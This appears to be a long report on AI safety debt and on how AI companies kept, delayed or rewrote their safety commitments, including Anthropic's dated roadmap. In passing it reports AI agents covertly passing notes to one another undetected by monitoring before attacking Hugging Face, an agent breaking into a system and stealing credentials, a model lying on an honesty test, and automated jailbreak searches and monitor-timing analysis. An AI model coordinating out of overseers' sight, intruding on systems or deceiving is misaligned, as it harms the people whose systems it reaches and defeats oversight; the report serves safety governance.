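Wallich and Douglas propose that companies track these gaps in an AI safety debt register made up of "debt cards". Each card states a safety claim and the evidence for it. It also describes the gap's trajectory (how it is likely to change), the exposure while it stays open, what the organization has decided to do, and when it will review that decision.

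Their example is a chatbot that becomes an agent. With invented details, the two versions of the card might look like this:

| Field | As a chatbot | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Staff can step in before a harmful answer leads to harm | Staff can stop a harmful action before it does damage |
| Evidence | In tests, reviewers found harmful answers within a day | None, because the tests covered only written answers |
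| Trajectory | Stable while the system only writes text | Worse with each new tool or faster model |
| Exposure | Users who follow bad advice, and people around them | Anyone whose data or systems the agent can reach |
| Decision | Keep the current monitoring | Keep the agent away from customer records until monitoring improves |
| Review date | In a year, or before the chatbot gets any tools | In three months, or before the next model or tool |

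In the second version, the old test results no longer count as evidence, even though the tests were sound when the company ran them. A tracker that recorded only "monitoring tested: yes" would look the same before and after the change.

Wallich and Douglas also say that a company can contain a harm only if the harm takes longer than detection and response combined. Suppose monitoring software checks the agent's activity once an hour and staff need another 30 minutes to shut the agent down. A problem may go unnoticed for 60 minutes, so the company can contain only harm that takes more than 90 minutes. A person who gets dangerous advice from the chatbot might take days to act on it, but the agent could copy a customer database to an outside computer in five minutes.

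The company could monitor the agent continuously and shut it down automatically. If detection took two minutes and shutdown took one, the company could contain the five-minute theft, but a later model that could copy the database in two minutes would fail the test again. The company could instead hold every large data transfer for two hours. That would work even with the hourly checks, and would keep working with faster models unless one found a way around the hold.

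The test should include the times for slow cases, because a typical time can be misleading. For example, monitoring might catch 19 out of 20 problems within two minutes, while staff find the other one only in a monthly audit. OpenAI's agents had passed notes to one another for months before the Hugging Face attack, and Gioino reports that the company's monitoring failed to flag what they were doing. A faster shutdown would not have helped, because detection came too late.

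The register is still a proposal, and no AI company appears to have reported trying it. One way to test it would be to give people documents from before July 2026 about several AI systems and ask them to write debt cards without knowing which systems later caused incidents. If the worst cards described those systems, that would be evidence that the cards add useful information.

### Too little time to test

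Even with a good register, people would have to collect new evidence each time the old evidence expired, and outside testers are short of time. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios in July 2026 that testers used to get about five weeks with a model before its release and now sometimes get as little as five days. His figures are one person's account, and his company would gain from longer testing, but other testers also told Axios they sometimes had days instead of weeks.

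Suppose a tester can run 2,000 tests a day. In five weeks that is 70,000 tests, and if the model passes them all, the tester can be fairly confident that it fails less than once in 23,000 tries. In five days the tester can run only 10,000, and if the model passes those, the tester can be equally confident only that it fails less than about once in 3,300 tries. Real testers may run even fewer tests, because they often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on usage.

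Harder tests also cost more. Models score so well on existing cybersecurity tests that a client asked Canal's company to build one around serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said each flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws could cost $1 million to $2 million, and the test would lose much of its value once the software's makers fixed them.

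Companies also have to investigate many incidents that have already happened. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Even at an hour each, 20,000 incidents would take ten people a year. Many may be trivial, but someone has to look at each one to find out. This leaves the same experts less time to work on safeguards, as in the backlog that creates its own repairs.

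Some safeguards are missing inside the AI companies themselves. At a briefing in September, Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said that models being tested internally had often undergone little safety testing, and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed." Gioino writes that OpenAI intentionally left its safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and that Anthropic ran its models without the monitoring it uses on public versions.

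Turning off a model's safeguards for a test can be reasonable, because testers want to know what the model could do without them. But the test environment then has to provide the protection, and in these cases it failed. The security company Xbow simply forgot to switch on its guardrails for a lab test, and its agent broke into a system and stole credentials.

The case for calling this safety debt, even under the narrow definition, is strongest when a company's own rules required the protection. OpenAI's published safety framework, for example, sets out which model capabilities call for which protections. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 a "High" cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), that rating should trigger several protections, including some against deceptive or unpredictable behavior when staff use a model heavily for internal research. Safety experts told the magazine that OpenAI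 lacked some of the required protections.

Companies have also reduced risk by slowing down. OpenAI delayed Astra's release over fears that hackers could use it, and Anthropic stopped testing its models on cybersecurity problems after disclosing its own breaches, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August. Stopping the tests prevented further accidents of the same kind, but it also delayed gathering evidence about what Anthropic's models could do. In October, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) concluded that AI progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially as risks now appear during development.

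### Would a register help?

A team with five days to test a model might reasonably prefer testing to filling in cards. Wallich and Douglas present the register as an addition to existing methods. They argue that it would help a company assess in advance how its evidence will degrade, and combine what separate teams know about gaps. Combining that knowledge matters in cases like the Zeebrugge ferry, where nobody saw how several local decisions fitted together. Reviewing 300 cards four times a year, at two hours each, would take only 2,400 hours a year, a little more than one full-time job. Employees would find it harder to write honest cards if they expected managers to punish them for reporting gaps.

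Companies might not need a register if customers and courts punished them for unsafe products. But customers are poorly placed to do this when, as Wallich and Douglas say, the harm falls largely on other people. Those people can sue, but usually only after the damage, and they may struggle to prove what the company knew. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues, from cases in fields such as aviation and nuclear energy, that thorough documentation reduces responsible developers' legal exposure. If so, liability would give companies a reason to keep a register. However, a card showing that a company knew about a gap and released the product anyway could help someone suing it, so some companies' lawyers would probably prefer vague cards or none at all.

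A register kept by the developer is also a form of self-assessment. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) points out that public companies do not audit their own accounts. It supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress that would license independent organizations to judge whether AI companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also argues for rigorous outside assessment. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute add that companies have changed the standards they set for themselves, which makes it risky to let them both choose the standard and judge whether they meet it.

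Debt cards would give an outside auditor something specific to check. The auditor could rerun the tests behind a random sample of cards and compare the register with the company's incident reports to look for unlisted gaps. This would work only if the company had to open its records. Companies now give testers access voluntarily, Lawrence Chan told Axios, so "you have to stay on their good side."

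The most tempting reason to postpone safety work is that future AI may be able to do it. This may turn out to be right, just as a cheaper sensor could have lowered the cost of the drone team's repair, but the evidence from 2026 is discouraging. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so many records that they had to rely on AI models to analyze them. According to Fortune (2026), one investigator, Redwood Research's chief scientist Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that this analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Alan Chan called the AI tools "super, super unreliable." Analyzing records is only one part of safety work, and newer models may do it better, but companies will depend on it if they want AI to supervise other AI.

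AI may also open new safety gaps faster, as it may with flaws in code. If it speeds up the arrival and repair of gaps equally, a backlog that is already growing will grow faster. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said in November 2026 that the distance between AI's power and people's control over it was growing dangerously fast. They may not be typical of the companies' staff, but their account contradicts the argument for waiting, which requires that distance to shrink.

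Hoping for a better tool later can also keep a team from using an adequate one now. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe similar behavior in procrastinators who skip a simple task because they plan a more ambitious one. A company that wants to wait for AI to do the work could set a date and a test. The test could be to give an AI system the records of past incidents that people have already analyzed, and count how many of the important events it finds. Until the system passes, the company would have to assign the work to people or limit what its models can do.

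## What became of AI companies' public safety promises?

AI companies have kept some of their public safety promises on time and others months late. They have rewritten several of the most demanding ones, including pledges to stop developing a model they could not make safe. Public promises are easier to track than a private backlog because anyone can save the text and the date, but outsiders still see mostly what the companies choose to publish.

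### How a promise becomes a score

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities and to protect the model weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to copy a model. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. Nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept these commitments.

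In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked from outside whether the companies had kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. For the commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams", for example, a company got a point if it named such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection got that point.

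The researchers used only material that the companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them scored every item separately, giving a source and a quotation each time. They agreed on 363 of the 480 items, and the whole team discussed and settled the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the promises were vague.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, but the paper gives two averages for it, 17% in the abstract and 23% in the results. The averages differ because Palantir is among 11 companies with no points in the text but has full marks in the score table. If Palantir should have zero, 17% is right and the overall average drops from 53.3% to 52.7%.

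Eight of the companies made no audio or image models, so they automatically passed four indicators about labeling AI-generated audio and images. Excluding those 32 scores, the overall average would be 50%.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The companies had promised public reporting in just one of the eight commitments, so a company could keep the others without reporting it publicly and get no credit. Secrecy is easiest to defend for weight security, where details might help a thief. But Wang and colleagues note that at least one company had published enough to pass each weight-security indicator, so the rest could probably have published more.

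High scores can mislead too. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child abuse. All 16 companies passed the indicator for reporting what their models can do, but they would have advertised those capabilities anyway. The scores therefore can't show how much of this work the companies did because of the promise.

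### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the next set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. The text, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to publishing a safety framework by the following summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields.

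Google met the deadline by releasing an updated framework on February 4, 2025, the week before the summit (Semafor, *Google releases new AI safety framework*, 2025). This was not much of a test, because Google had already published its first version on May 17, 2024, four days before the UK government published the commitments.

Other signatories published late or not at all. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 published frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Ten of those came from the original 16 signatories. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Mistral and Zhipu, which now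 calls itself Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026. The list can't show whether these companies decided against writing one or never got round to it.

A company that published on time may still have left out what it agreed to. In its comparison of the 12 frameworks, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies included both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The other six covered only part of the Seoul pledge, or none of it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have since replaced the versions that METR counted.

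Replacing a framework does not in itself break the Seoul promise. The signatories wrote that their approaches "may evolve in the future" and promised to explain any changes publicly, with reasons. Anyone judging a rewrite therefore has to compare the old and new wording. METR makes this easier by keeping a log of versions, and its *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023.

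### Nine companies and seven reviewers

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index relies on expert judgment instead of yes-or-no items. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies until June 3, 2026, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. They also sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and graded each company from A to F in the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades.

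| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for safety framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

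The Future of Life Institute gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text. The C is correct, because OpenAI scored below the 2.3 needed for a C+. But small differences between companies mean little. If all seven reviewers had graded every area, one reviewer raising OpenAI's grade by one letter in one area would have added about 0.024 to its score, enough for a C+.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks and that several members of its panel share its concerns. The institute's views also affect what its index measures. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Mistral told Axios that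 the index penalizes companies whose models anyone can download, because the businesses that use those models add their own safety controls.

These are good reasons to treat the letter grades as the opinion of a worried panel. But the institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if redlines are approached", a factual claim that readers can check against the companies' own documents.

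### What the companies now say about stopping

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. The changes at the other three companies are less clear-cut.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, saying "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared, along with a complaint that OpenAI had made testing for disinformation risks voluntary.

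OpenAI may not have used the clause that lets it out of its promise. Its *Preparedness Framework* still requires models that reach the "Critical" level of danger to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risks during development", whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the safeguards are sufficient. An internal safety group makes recommendations, company leaders can reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

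Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, covers models that could help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons. Google has to judge that its safeguards have reduced the risk of misuse to an acceptable level, but this "is required only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development." Google may therefore continue training such a model before the safeguards are ready.

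A reasonable argument for this exemption is that criminals can't misuse a model they can't reach. Google also still requires adequate security for the weights and safeguards for high-risk internal uses of models that might undermine human control. But keeping a model inside the company doesn't always protect outsiders. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were undergoing an internal test.

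Google may also consider "what capabilities and mitigations are available on other publicly available models" when it decides whether a release is acceptable. If a rival's equally capable model has few protections, Google's own release probably adds little risk. Each such decision can be sensible even as the total risk keeps rising. Suppose the first unprotected model leads to ten attacks a year and each later model adds one more. If ten more companies each release a model because the extra risk is small, the number of attacks doubles from ten to twenty a year.

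Google explains that some protections are worth much less if only one company adopts them, and that its own measures would effectively protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Google DeepMind (2025), in an announcement that it later updated, presents version 3.1 mainly as an extension, because it adds a lower warning level for less extreme risks. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, agrees that the update improved the framework overall, partly because of the new warning level and stronger security requirements, but finds the section on governance thin. Google thus strengthened some parts of the policy, although the institute's reviewers concluded that it had effectively voided the policy's pledge to pause.

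Meta's change is the hardest to judge. In version 1.1 of its framework, Meta wrote that if a model reached its critical threshold and it could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development". Meta removed that phrase from the current version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The action for a critical model is now "Develop with Mitigations", and Meta may continue "only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels".

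Read literally, the new rule still forbids Meta from developing a model that it can't make safe, and it covers more models than the old one. The old rule treated a model as critical if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that nothing else would make the catastrophe possible. The new rule also includes a model if its continued development could "substantially contribute" to one, and Meta has added loss of human control to its list of catastrophic risks. But a broken promise was easier to detect under the old wording, because outsiders might learn whether Meta had stopped work on a model. They can't easily tell whether Meta's managers were right to call a risk acceptable.

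According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. All of them want the other leading companies, including those in China, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. This condition makes sense for each company, because pausing alone may let a less careful competitor take the lead, but it also makes a pause much less likely. For example, if a joint pause needs five companies and each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five agree is about 33%.

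### A report, a deadline and a slowdown

A Google model shows how hard it can be to tell unfinished work from unpublished work. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Brittney Gallagher, describes the case and draws on records from the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. Gallagher writes that Google was then committed to evaluating a model again whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

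On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. It scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked for new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, Google said it had run further evaluations and found the model safe to release. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later with its own safety report. The release suggested to Gallagher that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

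Outsiders can't tell from the record whether Google's second answer is correct. If it is, Google did the safety work on time and published it a week late; otherwise, the public used a new model for a week before anyone had finished checking it.

Google changed the rule two months later. Under version 3.1, a large gain in ability now requires a full new assessment only if Google believes the gain could undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. This could avoid pointless work, such as when a model gets much better at translating poetry. But a dispute like the one over Deep Think would now depend on what Google believed at the time, which outsiders cannot check.

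xAI's framework was a plain case of lateness. The company had signed the Seoul commitments, but the draft it published in February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders. A more complete version followed in August 2025, six months after the deadline. In the terms used for other postponed tasks, xAI rescheduled the work and then finished it.

The finished version contained an unusually clear rule that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI explained that the limit did not apply because the model was for writing code. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control may be greater with coding models, because they often act on their own.

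A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just within the limit. That is weak evidence that it lies less than half the time. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that lies 51% of the time would score 49% or lower about one time in 10.

xAI's critics could catch it only because it had published a number. Reviewers for the institute complain that companies rarely do so, and Wang and colleagues also recommend more precise promises. But a precise promise is easier to break visibly, so a tracker that counts only broken promises will make vague companies look better than specific ones. To correct for this, it could also score how easily an outsider could tell whether a company had kept each promise.

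On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required for Critical models. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

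By August 18, OpenAI had paused two weeks of training aimed at preparing models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was also keeping its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on hold, and holding back many research tasks involving Astra or cybersecurity until they could meet a tougher security standard. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company cited the attack on Hugging Face and the evidence about Astra as its reasons, and wrote that it wanted "to take the time necessary" to meet its own standards. On September 1, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level. Two days later, it released the model and a safety overview.

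As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI kept this promise on time. It acted before it was certain about the danger, and it announced the delay itself. But most of the evidence that the safeguards were good enough comes from OpenAI, and it released the model less than four weeks after the first warning. It was also under heavy scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, so its conduct in August doesn't show what it would do under less scrutiny.

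OpenAI's record with less dangerous models is more disputed. In February 2026, it rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as "High" for cybersecurity. The framework appeared to require safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. In the model's safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not seem to meet that requirement. It argued that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in the text. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a company releases a model.

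OpenAI was rewriting the framework when it slowed Astra, so it could remove the ambiguity. It told reporters that models were now reaching levels of danger it had only imagined when it wrote most of the document in 2023. The new version could close the gap that GPT-5.3-Codex exposed or relax the rule that delayed Astra.

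## What does Anthropic's dated safety roadmap show?

Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals with target dates, called the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and keeps a public log of what happens to them. Of the 12 goals it set between February and October 2026, it finished five on time and one late, and retired one that it had only partly completed. It was still working on the other five in late November. The company grades its own progress, but outsiders can at least see the original dates, the changes and the reasons it gives for them.

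### A pledge gives way to a list

The roadmap began with version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Under earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause the development and release of a model if it could not implement the required protections. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent protections. Many people nevertheless took the pledge as binding, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

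Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy keeps the company's existing protections but moves stronger security against theft by hostile states to the recommendations for the industry. Anthropic argues that if one company paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace.

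Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay, both for models that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. It would delay such a model if it had a clear lead and could not yet make a strong case that the model was safe. It would also delay if all its close rivals had strong safety measures and its own were worse. Neither promise applies when a close rival has weak safeguards.

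The roadmap's goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic hopes that publishing them will act as a "forcing function", putting pressure on people to do work they would otherwise put off. It says that safety work often needs several departments to cooperate and can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. The roadmap is thus a mild commitment device, an arrangement that discourages backing out later, in this case mostly through embarrassment. Anthropic may change the goals, but says it will try not to weaken them simply because it can't achieve them. It must also discuss any missed goals in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months.

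### The argument over the change

Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of version 3.0, helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the old policy with one partial success. The policy required strong defenses against jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) for questions about chemical and biological weapons. This work depended on many busy people in different departments, and he believes Anthropic would not have achieved as much without such a policy.

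The next level of protection was much harder because, as people understood the old policy, Anthropic would have to defend its model weights against state-backed hackers, perhaps within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that without something like a pause, potentially for years. Staff could gamble on long shots or make gradual improvements and hope for more time. He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not reached the level that would trigger a pause, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments.

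Karnofsky concludes that a forcing function works best when the target is ambitious but achievable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extra effort would raise a team's chance of meeting one goal from 30% to 70%, and its chance of meeting a nearly impossible goal from 1% to 2%. The penalty for missing the second goal would have to be 40 times as large to give the team the same incentive. Having to stop training new models might well be 40 times worse than embarrassment, but the threat is weaker if staff expect the company to use its exception. Karnofsky admits he can't be confident the milder incentive will work.

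The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the change broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. His strongest objection in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is to the lack of any gate before release. Anthropic must make a good argument that a model is safe, but it also decides whether the argument is good. He also worries that a company with no duty to pause will not maintain its ability to do so. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also counted Anthropic among the companies that had weakened or voided their pledges.

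Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favorably. They still think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have alerted the public, whereas a report that admits high risk but defends the release would attract less attention. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company won't keep. They value the roadmap because its concrete goals make progress easier to judge. They also suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum staff or budget for those goals.

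### Twelve goals

Anthropic (2026) publishes its current goals alongside the log, which had 12 entries between April 2 and October 19. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the original wording and dates of goals that the company has finished, changed or retired. Each goal with its own target date has a separate row in the table.

| Goal | First target | Changes | Outcome by late November 2026 | Anthropic's explanation |
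|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three experimental security projects | April 1, 2026 | None | Done by April 2 | It had begun two projects |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | April 1, 2026 | None | Done March 29, with no follow-up goal | Other internal processes would provide enough pressure |
| Inventory for a highly secure research environment | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30 | Done September 30, without the planned focus on physical controls | It gave priority to a wider security upgrade, and later to "other work" |
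| Prototype for checking which model weights produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Renamed | Done September 30 | The prototype works on live systems |
| Policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | None | Published in June, counted July 8 | Its Advanced AI Framework fulfilled the goal |
| Automated search for jailbreaks | January 1, 2027 | None | Done October 6, 2026 | The system matched or beat the best human entries |
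| Keep Claude's training and behavior in line with its constitution | October 1, 2026 | Reworded July 10 | Partly done, retired October 19 | One check found nothing new, and it is rethinking its alignment goals |
| Automated investigation of attacks | January 1, 2027 | None | Open | None yet |
| Central, monitored records of AI development | January 1, 2027 | None | Open | None yet |
| Wider security upgrade | July 1, 2027 | Two areas added October 19 | Open | It is building more of its own data centers |
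| Policy proposal on embedded evaluators | December 15, 2026 | None since October 19, when it was set | Open | It replaces the earlier policy goal |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | January 15, 2027 | None since October 19, when it was set | Open | It replaces the earlier policy goal |

Measured against the first date Anthropic set for each goal, five were finished on time, one was late, one was retired and five are open. These figures rely on Anthropic's account of what it did, and use the date it finished the work even if it reported the result later. The late goal was also narrowed, but according to Anthropic, no other finished goal was. The first goal is counted as on time, although Anthropic wrote only that it had finished by April 2, a day after the target.

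Other counting rules would give different totals. If the security inventory is judged by its revised date, Anthropic finished six of the seven closed goals on time. A strict reader could instead reject the first goal for being a day late and the jailbreak goal for covering less than planned, which would leave three.

None of the seven lapsed. Anthropic gave an explanation each time it removed a goal, whereas Zampetti and colleagues found explanations for only about 8% of the debt comments that programmers removed. But twelve public goals are much easier to track than thousands of code comments.

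### Why the security inventory was late

The inventory was part of a project to find out how Anthropic's work would change under extreme security. On May 5, ten days before the deadline, the company postponed it by four and a half months to speed up the wider security upgrade. After early discussions, the company also doubted that isolated computer networks would be feasible within the next year or two.

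The delay looks more like a deliberate change of priorities than neglect. Anthropic set a new date before missing the old one, and had by then learned something about the project. It also moved the resources to another safety goal. Outsiders can't see whether it could have taken resources for that goal from product work instead.

By October, Anthropic had completed the inventory and built test environments to measure how much tighter security would slow people down. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, so the postponed study seems to have been worth finishing despite the earlier doubts. But it had not focused on matching physical security controls, which were part of the project as a whole. The phase due in September strictly required only an inventory and an early analysis of costs and timelines, so a lenient reader could call the goal late but complete. On October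 19, Anthropic added data center physical security to the wider upgrade, due in July 2027, which may cover some of the missing work.

In the May version of its roadmap, Anthropic (2026) listed one deadline for these projects as September 15. In July, it corrected the date to September 30 and recorded the change as a fix for a typing error. A log entry from May had already set the later date. Without that entry, the correction would have looked like a second delay.

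### Goals that end in a decision

The data retention goal was to produce an internal report on how long Anthropic should keep customers' data. Anthropic guarantees some customers that it will keep none, which protects their privacy but makes misuse harder to detect. It had promised that within six weeks of the report it would either publish a new goal or announce that it wouldn't. It met that deadline by announcing that it would not publish one. It had started a major project to change its practices for certain future models, and did not think another public date would help.

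The promise kept the question from lapsing, but it did not guarantee any further work with a public date. Outsiders now cannot tell if the project falls behind. The goal on the pace of AI development, due in January, has the same form. Anthropic can meet it by publishing a policy or explaining why it decided not to.

Anthropic met its first policy goal with the Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), which contains proposals mainly for the US federal government. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, reported the framework's publication on June 10, three weeks before the target. The log did not list the goal as fulfilled until a week after the target, so a reader relying only on the log's dates would have thought Anthropic met it late.

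The next policy goal, a proposal on embedded evaluators, is due on December 15, 2026. Anthropic had recorded no outcome for it as of late November. Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside an AI company with about as much access as an employee. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see and no settled way to fund them. The proposal is supposed to address both problems and explain how to protect the evaluators' independence.

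Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since written about some of the same issues. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, proposes five principles for AI legislation, one of which is embedded evaluators. If Anthropic counts the essay towards the December goal, readers can check whether it covers access, funding and independence.

### One early finish and one retirement

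The clearest success in the log is the automated search for jailbreaks. Anthropic runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the jailbreaks they find, and wanted an internal system at least as good as all the participants together. Anthropic compared the two on eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took one to two days, while the bounties took weeks to months.

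Anthropic had described this test in advance, so it could not pick a flattering one afterwards. But the goal covered chemical and biological weapons, and the reported results cover only classifiers for biological weapons. The 24 combinations also reuse the same eight questions, so they are weaker evidence than 24 separate tests would be.

The alignment goal went less well. It concerned Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Anthropic reports that it kept the public version up to date, tested its models against it, and used interpretability methods, which examine what happens inside a model. It had also planned to test its safety arguments thoroughly, for example by checking whether its methods could detect models it had deliberately trained to misbehave. It did less of this testing than planned and gave no reason.

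In February, Anthropic expressed high confidence in the parts of these assessments that did not depend on interpretability and moderate confidence in the parts that did. It later reported success with interpretability but fell short on the testing, so its stated confidence was a poor guide to which part would succeed.

Anthropic also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against the constitution, because the check had found nothing that existing reviews missed. That is a good reason if the check works, but a check that overlooks problems would also find nothing. Anthropic could test this by planting known violations in a sample and counting how many the check and the existing reviews each find.

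Anthropic had already loosened one part of this goal in July, in a change it described as a clarification. At first, it had to update the public constitution within 90 days of a relevant internal update. Under the new wording, the 90 days begin when it deploys a model trained on the new text, even if only internally. If Anthropic revised the document on January 1 and deployed the model on May 1, the deadline for publishing the revision would move from April 1 to July 30. The new rule still ensures that the public text eventually matches the models in use, but people might wait much longer to read a revision.

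Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after the goal's deadline. Until then, readers of the log could not tell whether the company had finished the work, missed the date or abandoned it. The roadmap now has no dated alignment goal, although Anthropic's policy names alignment as one of the four areas a roadmap should cover. Anthropic says it is considering which goals would work best. It also thinks its AI systems could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, which would leave little time to choose goals.

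### Anthropic grades itself

The log is good evidence that Anthropic published dates, changed some of them openly and admitted to some unfinished work. It is weaker evidence that the finished work was good, because the company chose the goals, judged the results and removed some details from the public version. Anthropic says it removed those details to protect intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. All full-time employees can read the full version, so some people outside management could notice a misleading entry.

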